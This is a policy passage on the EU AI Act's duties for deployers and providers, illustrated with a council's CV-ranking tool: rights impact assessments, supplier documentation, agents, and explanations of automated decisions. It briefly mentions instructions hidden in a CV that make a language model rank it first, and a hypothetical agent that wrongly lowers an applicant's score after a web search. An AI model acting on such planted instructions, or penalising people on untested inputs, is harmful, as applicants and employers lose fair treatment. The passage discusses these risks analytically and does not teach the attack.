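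There is little evidence on how carefully departments answer the questions. One published example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning tool for managing the workload of Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. The tool had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which was too low for the deduction. Because the tool was rated Level I, the department did not have to arrange a peer review or give notice that it was using it. One case is not enough to establish whether departments tend to understate their risks.

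Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the maximum has changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126, so a score of 30 was 24% of the maximum, close to the top of Level I. The same score is 18% of the current maximum. The officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

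Adding the risk scores for different rights into one total can hide a serious harm. A tool that discriminates badly but uses little data could get a lower total risk score than one that collects a lot of data and treats everyone fairly. Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar who set out elements of a model template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), avoids this problem in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a method he wrote for EU-funded researchers. It rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging across rights, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The method is advice, not official EU guidance.

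In October, the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT) released a free program that also rates each affected right separately, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

For the CV tool, separate ratings are more informative, because a low privacy risk does not help an applicant whom the tool marks down for having been ill. The EU could usefully copy Canada's rule that a higher level automatically brings stricter safeguards, because a severe rating under Article 27 would have no automatic consequence.

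### Obstacles for the council

The council did not build the tool, so it depends on the provider for much of part (d). If the provider supplies only an average error rate, the council cannot tell that people with career gaps are far more likely to lose out. FRA suggests using the assessment to check whether the provider has supplied all the information it should have. The council would do better to check before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another provider.

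If this council copied the provider's own assessment, it would save effort but leave out facts the provider does not know, such as that the council reads only 35 CVs for each vacancy. If ten councils copied the same text, they would also all repeat any mistake in it.

The assessment overlaps with the data protection impact assessment that the council already has to make under the GDPR. The GDPR requires one when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, and using software to evaluate thousands of job applicants almost certainly meets that test. Both assessments describe the system, the people affected, the risks and the safeguards. FRA considers that deployers should be able to refer to the findings of the data protection assessment when completing the fundamental rights one.

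Combining the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in one document is sensible, though the document may be long. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from Catalonia, is 64 pages when blank. Combining the two can also improve the rights assessment, because the data protection part covers necessity and proportionality, which Article 27(1) does not mention.

However, the rights assessment should not depend on the data protection assessment. In FRA's study, an expert said that the police had made no assessment of a system they used to detect false complaints, because they believed it processed no personal data. Another expert thought that it did, but a person whom the police wrongly suspect of lying suffers the same harm either way.

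The council also benefits if the assessment finds little risk. By the time it completes the form, it may have paid for the tool and announced the savings, and the official writing the assessment may report to the manager who bought the tool. Even an honest official can understate the risks under these conditions. FRA interviewed a deployer of software that estimates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, who said that two audits had found no bias related to the variables it used. An expert said that the software appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. Both could be right, since variables that look neutral can still produce unequal results, but a deployer satisfied with the audits has little reason to check for such results.

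The council could improve the assessment by completing it before buying the tool and having someone outside the recruitment department carry it out. Neither change would replace external scrutiny. FRA concludes that self-assessment works properly only alongside independent, well-resourced oversight.

### Consulting the people affected

Article 27 does not require the council to consult anyone. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text would have made most deployers seek input from representatives of affected groups and allow six weeks for a reply, but Recital 96 of the final Act only suggests involving them. Data protection law goes slightly further by requiring organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

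*Proposing PaFRIA* sets out a participatory process that deployers could use to meet their duty under the Act. FRA encourages deployers to involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, recommended that the public be consulted on the template and that those carrying out assessments have expertise in rights. The public consultation is now under way.

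The main argument for consultation is that affected people may notice problems that the deployer would miss. When FRA asked six parents about software that assesses children's reading, only one said they knew such systems existed, but some pointed out that the software might misjudge a child who stuttered or spoke a dialect. Similarly, a disability organisation might tell the council that some applicants leave out periods of illness while others explain them, and that the tool should not penalise either group.

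Consultation can also become a formality. If the council invites comments on a vague summary after signing the contract, people can do little except object. They need to know how many CVs the recruiters read, how often the tool is wrong and what the council is still willing to change.

The cost of such an assessment is harder to justify for a small public body. Suppose two meetings with ten people cost €5,000, including staff time. That is 25 cents for each application the council receives in a year, but about €17 for each application in a small town that receives 300. Reading all 300 CVs would take the town only 15 hours, however, so it may not need a ranking tool.

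The objection is stronger when the alternative to the software is worse. A small ambulance service might need a system that prioritises emergency calls, and money spent on consultation meetings would not be available for crews. Several ambulance services using the same system in similar ways could reduce the cost by consulting people together, since the wording of Article 27(2) does not limit deployers to relying on their own earlier assessments. Each service would still have to add local facts, such as the languages its callers speak and who takes over when the system fails.

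## Passing information from developers to the organisations that use a system

The council can only assess the risks it knows about, and most of what it knows about the CV tool comes from the company that sells it. That company relies on the maker of the language model for information. Under the AI Act, the company must produce a technical file, build logging into the tool and write instructions for use, and its suppliers must give it the information it needs to comply. Even so, some of the information the council needs is lost at each step.

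### The technical file, the instructions and the logs

The technical file is the fullest record. Article 11 requires the company to write it before the tool goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include:

- how the company developed the tool, including how it used or changed other firms' models
- the main design choices, assumptions and trade-offs
- where the data came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned it
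- test methods and metrics, with dated and signed reports
- accuracy overall and for specific groups of people
- risk management, human oversight and the plan for monitoring after sale
- changes to the tool that the company has planned in advance

An inspector should be able to see from this file which CVs the company used for testing and how it justified its choice of metrics. The file is for the market surveillance authority and, where a product needs an outside assessment, the notified body that carries it out, so the council has no right to read it.

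The council gets the instructions for use instead. Article 13 requires them to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is a difficult combination. They must cover the tool's intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the oversight measures, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The company must include performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", whereas Annex IV requires these figures in the technical file without that condition.

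A company might therefore record in the file that its tool often misses people with career gaps, but give customers only an overall figure. Article 13 also requires the instructions to mention known risks to fundamental rights, so this omission would be hard to defend for a recruitment tool, but the council would not know that anything was missing.

Article 12 requires the tool to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the tool in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a recruitment company largely decides what to log. A useful entry would include the time, the model version, the applicant's score and rank, and whether a recruiter opened the CV. The council could use that last item to check whether its recruiters read 35 CVs for each vacancy.

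If the tool runs on the company's servers, the company may hold the logs. The council only has to keep logs under its own control, so it should agree on access to the company's logs in the contract.

### What the council could find out

| What the council wants to know | Where the answer should be | Can the council see it? |
|---|---|---|
| How many suitable applicants does the tool miss? | Instructions and technical file | Yes, if the company chose recall as a metric |
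| Does it miss more people with career gaps? | Technical file, and probably the instructions | Probably |
| Why did the company accept that error rate? | Technical file | Only if the contract allows it |
| Which model version ranked a particular applicant? | Logs, if the company records it | Only with access to the logs |
| What text did the language model learn from? | The model maker's own records | Only a public summary |

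Documents can also leave out a fact that changes how recruiters should read a score. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, describe an audit of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They mapped each point where someone or something made a decision and what information was available there. They used the provider's documents, a demonstration and four interviews to study the tool, and another ten interviews to study the municipality's existing hiring process.

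The tool interviewed applicants through a chatbot, scored each answer separately and combined the scores into a ranking. Software did most of the scoring, but the provider sometimes sent interviews to human assessors. Recruiters could see every question, answer and score, but not whether a person or a model had produced each score.

The difference mattered because the software scored one translated answer at a time, without any other information about the applicant, while the human assessors read the whole interview and could pick up clues about the applicant's background. The provider's tests had found no detectable bias by sex or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models, but neither its tests nor its risk management fully covered the human assessors. Applicants did not know about the assessors and thought that AI would evaluate their answers.

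The provider could have fixed this with a one-word label next to each score. A longer description of the scoring models would not have helped. Three months later, the municipality had added checkpoints and documentation routines to its hiring process. The details of the case are confidential, so outsiders cannot check them, and Brännström co-owns the firm that carried out the audit.

### What the model's maker has to share

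Article 53 requires the maker of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documentation. The more detailed set, specified in Annex XI, is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. It covers how the maker trained the model and why it made its main design choices. The other set, specified in Annex XII, is for firms that build on the model. It includes the model's intended tasks, its input and output formats, what firms need to integrate it, and general information about its training data.

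Punzi and colleagues point out that everything in the second set is also in the first, so the firm responsible for the finished recruitment tool knows less about the model than the authorities do. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model makers includes a standard documentation form, but it largely keeps the same division.

The company therefore never sees the training data, so it cannot rule out that the data includes the CVs it uses to test the tool. If it does, as could happen with a public collection of CVs, the test results could be misleadingly good. The company can reduce this risk by testing on CVs that have never been online.

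For other purposes, the missing data may matter less than it seems. A large language model learns from so much text that nobody could read it all and predict how the model would score a payroll officer with a two-year career gap. The company could find out more directly with an ablation test, which means removing one item from a CV and measuring how the score changes. Punzi and colleagues list such tests among the evidence a company can produce even with a closed model. With an open model, the company could also analyse which features of a CV contributed most to a score.

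Article 53 exempts the makers of free and open-source models from both sets of documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. But Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement with the tool's provider, has no such exemption for general-purpose models. Someone who publishes a free model online could therefore have to sign a contract with a provider they may not know exists, even though they don't have to supply the standard documentation.

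If the company retrained the model on CVs, it could become the provider of a modified model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest this happens if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, a threshold that a recruitment firm is very unlikely to reach. Even then, according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, its duties as a model provider would cover only the modification. For example, it would have to document the new data.

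### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires written agreements between the tool's provider and its suppliers, which are meant to fill the gaps that Article 53 leaves. In March 2026, EU parliamentary officials provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to the makers of general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*. The amended text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, now lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide.

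A small recruitment company has little power to negotiate such an agreement with a large model maker, and will often have to accept the maker's standard terms. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which the company could cite in negotiations, but Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it had not yet done so.

A supplier can also object that the information is a trade secret. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests handling information according to its sensitivity:

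- The supplier publishes general facts, such as what the model is for and which version they apply to.
- It shares test results and methods privately with the provider, under a confidentiality agreement.
- It shows the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party.

Suppose the model's maker knows of a way to hide instructions in a CV that make the model rank it first. A trusted tester could try the attack on the company's tool and report whether it worked, without revealing the method. This seems better than full disclosure or none. However, Article 25(4) requires the supplier, here the model's maker, to help the tool's provider. Schnurr notes that the article currently gives the supplier no separate legal basis for sharing the information with a regulator instead.

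A long supply chain can also require a company to negotiate many agreements. Suppose the company builds its tool on a hosted AI assistant, which uses three language models and four data services from other firms. If the company needed an agreement with every supplier, it would have to negotiate eight. If each firm dealt only with its direct suppliers, the company would negotiate one and the assistant's operator would negotiate the other seven.

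Schnurr reads the wording of Article 25(4) as favouring separate agreements with each supplier, but recommends passing information along the chain because a company may not know who all its suppliers are. He would also limit the duties to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. This approach is more practical, but the Act contains little on what firms further up the chain owe each other, so information could get lost between them. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the paper's series. Suppliers like these would benefit from narrower duties, although according to the paper they are not responsible for its contents.

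Interviews suggest that many firms take their suppliers' compliance on trust. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their core business. Ten raised the problem of what the researchers call "blind faith in third-party compliance", and 11 described relying too much on good faith and assumptions. The researchers recruited people through their own networks, so these proportions may not apply across industry. But seven of the participants worked for software companies, and a council's recruitment department, which probably has less technical expertise, is unlikely to be better at checking a supplier.

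### When a buyer becomes the provider

The council would take on the provider's duties if it put its own name on the tool, substantially modified it, or turned another system into a high-risk one. Article 25 allows a contract to allocate the duties differently in the first case.

After such a change, the original provider is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new one. Since the 2026 amendment, this help includes, where relevant:

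- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- known limitations and failure modes
- access to the system for testing and validation

A buyer that becomes a provider is therefore entitled to more information than an ordinary customer. It loses this entitlement if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. A maker of general office software has good reason to put this restriction in its terms.

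It is often unclear when a modification is substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change to the retailer's tool | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it for promotions, and adds staff attendance data and video analysis | Probably |
| The retailer uses it for all its vacancies | Unclear |
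| The retailer retrains it on the latest year of similar applications | Unclear |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the tool's settings | Unclear |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model | Depends on what its original assessment covered |

Changing the settings is probably the most worrying of these for a buyer, because a recruiter could do it in a minute without realising that it might make their employer a provider. The developer could prevent this by testing a range of settings in its original assessment and locking any outside that range.

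The council could also become a provider without buying a recruitment tool. CERRE considers an employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. Human resources staff rank applicants themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is unclear whether this gives the assistant a high-risk purpose. If every such use did, thousands of employers could become providers of systems they know almost nothing about. But exempting all such uses would let an employer effectively get a ranking, without becoming a provider, by asking for a comparison table.

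The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. No draft of either seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In the meantime, the council could tell staff which uses of its general assistant are not allowed in recruitment.

### Updates that make earlier tests out of date

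Changing a tool's language model can alter how the tool behaves without changing anything the council sees. In the retailer example from CERRE, the vendor's new model significantly changes the accuracy of the tool's predictions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared older and newer models and showed that a swap can also reverse the direction of a bias. A company that switches to a cheaper model cannot assume that the new one will follow its instructions as reliably.

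An update can greatly change which applicants are shortlisted without changing the accuracy figure. Suppose the old and new versions of the CV tool each miss 10 of the same 100 suitable applicants, but only two people are missed by both. Recall is 90% for both versions, so the figure in the instructions is still correct. But the new version misses eight people whom the old one would have shortlisted. If six of them have foreign qualifications, the update has moved much of the harm onto one group. The company should therefore run both versions on the same CVs and check who gained and who lost, as well as comparing the averages.

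A change that the company foresaw in its original conformity assessment does not legally count as a substantial modification. The company could write a plan that allows a new model version if recall stays above a set level and no group's results get noticeably worse. CERRE observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, but a plan that allowed any future model would make the assessment almost meaningless.

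If a change is substantial, the company must carry out a new conformity assessment. The EU's general guide to product rules does not require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, which may reduce the work. But a new language model may leave few aspects unaffected.

Small updates can also add up. Five updates that each lowered recall by one percentage point would take it from 90% to 85%, although no single update looked substantial. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for this, but acknowledges the extra work for providers. A simpler safeguard would be to compare each new version with the one the company originally assessed, instead of with the previous one.

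An update to one system can even affect others that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one tool scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. If the first tool's provider recalibrates the scores, they may become more accurate, but the alarm could become less reliable because its provider tested it with the old scores. Neither provider is well placed to notice this alone. The hospital can see both tools, but it needs advance notice of the update so that it can test them together.

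The council should ask for the same notice. The company could keep using a fixed version of the language model to avoid unexpected changes, but only while the model's maker supports it.

### Agents

An AI agent plans a series of steps and uses other software to carry them out. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes recruitment agents that screen and rank applicants, book interviews through a calendar and draft rejection emails. The company can describe in advance the inputs and outputs of a tool that only ranks CVs, but an agent's inputs and outputs can vary from one applicant to the next.

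Suppose the council's agent can search the web. For most applicants it reads only the CV, but for one it looks up a former employer and finds a news story about a fraud there. It then gives her a lower score, although she had nothing to do with the fraud. The company may never have tested a case like this. The search engine influenced her score, but its operator probably doesn't know it is supplying a high-risk system. Schnurr notes that such services are often free to use but not open source, so they do not clearly fall under the exemption from written agreements. A company is unlikely to get a search engine's operator to sign such an agreement.

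*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. It also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This does not rule out every recruitment agent, because one that can use only a short list of tools and records every action is much easier to document and test. The company could also turn off web searches, which would make the agent less capable but remove an input nobody can vouch for.

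General-purpose agents can also make it unclear who is responsible. A manager might ask one to "fill the vacant payroll post", and the agent might rank applicants as one of its steps. Article 25 makes someone a provider if they modify a system's intended purpose, but nobody in this example set out to do that. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to such cases and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the organisation using it. It would seem unfair to treat the manager's request as a decision to build a recruitment system, but if nobody is responsible, applicants lose all the protection of the high-risk rules.

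### Whether more documentation would help

Software can automate some documentation work. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested TERE4AI, an open-source program that searches a system's documents for facts that determine which parts of the Act apply. A user can correct these facts before the program works out the risk level. A language model then writes requirements for that system, each linked to the relevant wording in the Act.

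The researchers tried it on a CV-ranking tool and a medical imaging tool, and it produced 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated a sample of 37. A majority of the experts judged all 37 correct and complete, 35 clear, and 36 specific to the system. The two requirements they did not judge clear were both about Article 13, which requires clear instructions, and had descriptions of 297 and 353 words.

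These are promising results for a first draft, but the experts were not lawyers. They compared each requirement with the passages it cited but did not check whether the program had missed others. A sixth expert, whose partial answers the researchers reported separately, gave low marks for clarity to nine of the 17 requirements they rated. The study also did not compare the program with another method, such as asking an ordinary chatbot.

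The documents were the program's main limitation. It left 38 of the 44 facts it looked for about the CV-ranking tool unknown, yet still produced 126 requirements. Automation can therefore give a company a long list of duties even when its documents contain little information about the system, but it cannot supply test results that nobody has produced.

People who want fuller documentation argue that providers cannot manage risks they know nothing about. Punzi and colleagues believe that access to the more detailed Annex XI information would help firms that build on a model meet their own duties. Documentation is also useful in itself, because a company that has to report its results for disabled applicants first has to measure them. An authority investigating a complaint needs detailed records even if no customer reads them.

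The opposing view is that few people can use all this documentation. Answers to all 488 questions in the toolkit by Punzi and colleagues could fill hundreds of pages. Two recruiters with a vacancy to fill would not read them, and many councils have nobody who could judge whether the answers were good. Readers can also miss a crucial fact more easily in a longer document, such as who actually scored the interviews.

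There is a strong case for giving fuller documentation to authorities and to companies that build on other firms' models, because they have specialists who can use it, but a much weaker case for giving it to the council. The council would learn more from trying the tool on a few of its own past vacancies and checking which suitable applicants the tool missed. It also needs a short list of items in the contract: the current model version, results for the groups most at risk, any human involvement in scoring, access to the logs, and notice before the model changes. Public buyers can start from the EU's model contract clauses for AI, which Punzi and colleagues describe as a way to reduce the imbalance in negotiations.

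## Explaining decisions to the people affected

The tool ranks the payroll applicant 140th after her cancer treatment. Nobody reads her CV, and she receives a standard rejection. She has no right to see the provider's documents, but EU law gives her three other rights.

| Right | When it applies | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Notice (AI Act, Article 26(11)) | An Annex III system makes a decision about her or helps someone make it | That the council uses a high-risk AI system |
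| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The council bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Access (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", and the consequences for her |

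The council must give the notice even if nobody asks. The text from the European Commission does not specify when the council must give it or how detailed it must be, so a sentence in the job advertisement might be enough. If the council also used the tool for promotions, Article 26(7) would require it to tell the affected staff and their representatives before using the tool.

The explanation right in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that people make with help from AI, as well as fully automated ones, which is its main advantage over the GDPR. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, takes this to mean that Article 86 gives way whenever the GDPR's explanation right applies. The applicant would be wise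 to cite both rights, because which one she has depends on whether a recruiter really took part in the decision, and she cannot easily tell.

The notice duty starts on 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so formally Article 86 has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably fail, so the GDPR matters most for now.

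### What the Court of Justice has decided

A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind the assessment. The agency described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because lenders decide whether to grant loans.

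The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) rejected that argument. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when someone else "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, as the German court had pointed out, the duty to share information would fall on the bank, which does not have the information the agency holds.

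The same reasoning probably covers the council's tool, because recruiters read only the first 30 CVs and five random ones, so a rank of 140 almost always means rejection. If it does, the GDPR prohibits the decision, however well the council explains it, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. When the council relies on a contract or consent, it must also let her obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision.

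The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The company that ran the assessment told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

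An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to have the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The company would also have had to list scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result.

The CJEU instead held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, and the complexity of the calculations did not excuse the company from explaining them. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from the score the company had sent her, it also had to explain the difference.

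This makes explanations easier to read but harder to check. An expert could have recalculated her score from the formula, but she has to take a summary largely on trust. She can still use her general right of access to obtain the data about her, including the profile the company generated, and look for mistakes.

A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The company behind the CV tool would have to show a judge its instructions to the language model, even if it might be able to withhold them from an applicant.

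The case also shows how slow it can be to enforce this right. An Austrian court ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU gave its judgment in February 2025. Few people would spend more than five years seeking an explanation for a refused phone contract, let alone for one of many job applications.

Later cases have added less than they seem to. The CJEU's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) concerned someone who subscribed to a company's newsletter and asked for access to their data 13 days later. Reed Smith's *Access denied even the first data subject access request can be abusive* reports that the court allowed companies to refuse even a first request if it is abusive, but also widened their exposure to compensation claims. A rejected applicant who wants to know why she was ranked 140th has an obvious, legitimate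 reason to ask.

National courts have referred two cases about Article 86 to the CJEU. One, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (EUR-Lex, 2025), concerns whether a mobile phone customer may learn how a company's software generated her invoices. The other, C-245/25, concerns whether an expert's verification of the software's result is enough, according to EU Law Radar. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argues that neither can succeed under Article 86, at least not yet. Phone bills are also a poor fit for the article because Annex III does not list them.

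The Commission proposed changes to data protection law that could weaken the GDPR right. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22, the rule on automated decisions.

### Dividing a score among its causes

The rulings do not require a particular technique. One common choice is feature attribution, which estimates how much each fact about a person raised or lowered their score. Many tools do this with Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the players in a game.

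Suppose the CV tool considers only experience and career gaps, and gives the payroll applicant 0.25. The average applicant scores 0.30. If the tool knew only her experience, it would give her 0.50, and if it knew only about her gap, 0.20. The effect of each fact depends on which one the tool learns first, so the method averages over both orders:

| Order | Effect of experience | Effect of the gap |
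|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.25 − 0.50 = −0.25 |
| Gap first | 0.25 − 0.20 = +0.05 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.125 | −0.175 |

The two averages add up to −0.05, which is exactly the difference between her score and the average. With *d* features, the contribution of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of the other features, *v*(*S*) is the tool's score when it is given only those features, and the sum covers every possible *S*.

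A tool usually cannot run with facts missing, so the software fills them in from other people's data. The choice of those people can reverse the explanation. Suppose the company compares her with shortlisted candidates, who average 0.60. With only her experience filled in, the score is 0.55, with only her gap it is 0.35, and with both it is still 0.25. Experience now contributes:

½ × [(0.55 − 0.60) + (0.25 − 0.35)] = −0.075

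The gap contributes −0.275. Her experience counts in her favour in the first explanation and against her in the second, although the tool, her CV and her score are the same. Both explanations are correct because she has more useful experience than the average applicant but less than the people on the shortlist.

According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the usual calculation explains why someone got their score instead of the average one. There may be no one with the average score. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the comparison group to fit the question. A rejected applicant wants to know why she missed the shortlist, so the council should compare her with the people who made it, and tell her that it used this comparison.

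A company could also easily hide a factor's influence through its choice of comparison group. If it compared her only with applicants who had identical career gaps, the gap would contribute exactly zero to the explanation, because replacing hers with theirs would change nothing. Comparing women only with other women would remove sex from an explanation in the same way. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) uses restricted comparisons legitimately, explaining predictions for older men first against the general population and then against other older men. The two comparisons answer different questions, and a dishonest company could present only the more convenient answer.

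In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2023), Laberge and colleagues skewed the sample of comparison cases to make a sensitive characteristic look less important in a SHAP explanation. They did not change the model, and the auditor's checks did not detect the manipulation. An authority that wants to rely on such an explanation should therefore choose the comparison cases itself.

### How stable the explanations are

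Even an honest company can get different explanations from one run to the next. Calculating Shapley values exactly for a model with *d* features requires 2^(*d*−1) combinations for each feature, or more than 500,000 when there are 20 features, so software estimates them from samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affects explanations from SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values. They kept the model and the person fixed and ran the explanation five times, with a new sample of 100 comparison cases each time.

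On a large credit dataset with one type of neural network, the feature ranked most important differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. An applicant could be told one day that her debts mattered most and the next day that her age did. Such changes were much rarer on two smaller datasets, where the top feature stayed the same about 96% to 97% of the time. The explanation could change between runs even when the model's prediction was confident.

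A company can make its explanations more consistent between runs and still get results that differ from a calculation on the full data. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random samples with cluster averages, the results varied much less. But for a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features differed substantially from those of the full-data calculation in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages, compared with 6% with random samples.

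Explanation methods also disagree with each other. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes earlier work by Krishna and colleagues in which three popular methods often contradicted one another on four real datasets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the rankings from methods widely treated as interchangeable had median correlations below 0.5, where 1 means identical order. It also cautions against overinterpreting this result, because many of the methods compute different quantities. Disagreement points to a fault only if the methods share the same comparison cases and settings.

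Sharing a definition is hard, even among people who use Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, showed that there are many ways to apply these values, with very different results, and that some give credit to features the model never uses. This complicates the argument, often made by supporters, that Shapley values are the only method with certain desirable properties. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that data in tables rarely has a neutral starting point, so choosing zero, the mean or the median can change how much credit each feature gets.

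The choice of model also affects the explanation. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of pairs, the correlation between the two models' feature rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but linear models often disagreed with tree-based ones. In one illustration, a tree-based model labels a defendant high-risk mainly because of prior convictions, and a linear model does so mainly because of age.

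Despite this finding, an explanation of a particular model can still be accurate, just as two recruiters can reject the same person for different reasons and each describe their own reasons accurately. An applicant needs to know how the tool that ranked her works, not how another model works. But the finding is a strong argument against the common shortcut of training a simple model to imitate a complicated one and then explaining the simple one.

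*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied". A leading reason that changes with each run is hard to reconcile with that requirement. The company could run the calculation several times and report only the reasons that keep appearing. This would have taken little time for the small credit models, because Hwang and colleagues needed about ten seconds per person for each run. However, each explanation used up to 1,024 combinations and 100 comparison cases, or roughly 100,000 evaluations of the model, which would be impractical for a large language model reading CVs.

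### Counterfactuals and the choice between them

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. It is easy to understand, and the CJEU's suggestion about varying someone's data resembles it closely. The company can produce one by editing a CV and running the tool again. Suppose it tries three edits to the payroll applicant's CV:

| Change | New rank |
|---|---|
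| No career gap | 22nd |
| A payroll certificate | 27th |
| Three more years of experience | 29th |

Either change would have put her among the 30 whose CVs the recruiters read, so both explanations are true. If the council mentions only the certificate, she may pay for a course and never find out that the tool penalised her for having been ill. If it mentions only the gap, she has grounds for a complaint but doesn't know how to improve her next application.

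These answers serve different purposes. Researchers use "recourse" for steps that would get someone a better result next time, such as paying off a loan. Contesting a decision means arguing that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats the two as counterparts and argues that common explanation methods, including counterfactuals, are of limited use for contesting decisions. A counterfactual shows how the tool behaves, but that behaviour may be proper. To win an appeal, the applicant needs a reason why the council should have decided differently.

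*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) examines how far counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions. It cites the concern that these explanations can miss the context of a decision or the factors that determined it. Only records of real appeals could show how often the explanations lead to successful appeals.

A counterfactual would help with the career gap because it would reveal an objectionable reason. It would help much less if the tool had misread her CV and missed one of her jobs. "You would have ranked higher with more experience" sounds like a fair reason, and she would not know that the tool had overlooked four years of it. A list of the facts the tool took from her CV would expose the mistake. The council should therefore send that list with any counterfactual. It should also always mention a change involving illness, sex or another protected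 characteristic that would have altered the result, even if a smaller change would have done so too.

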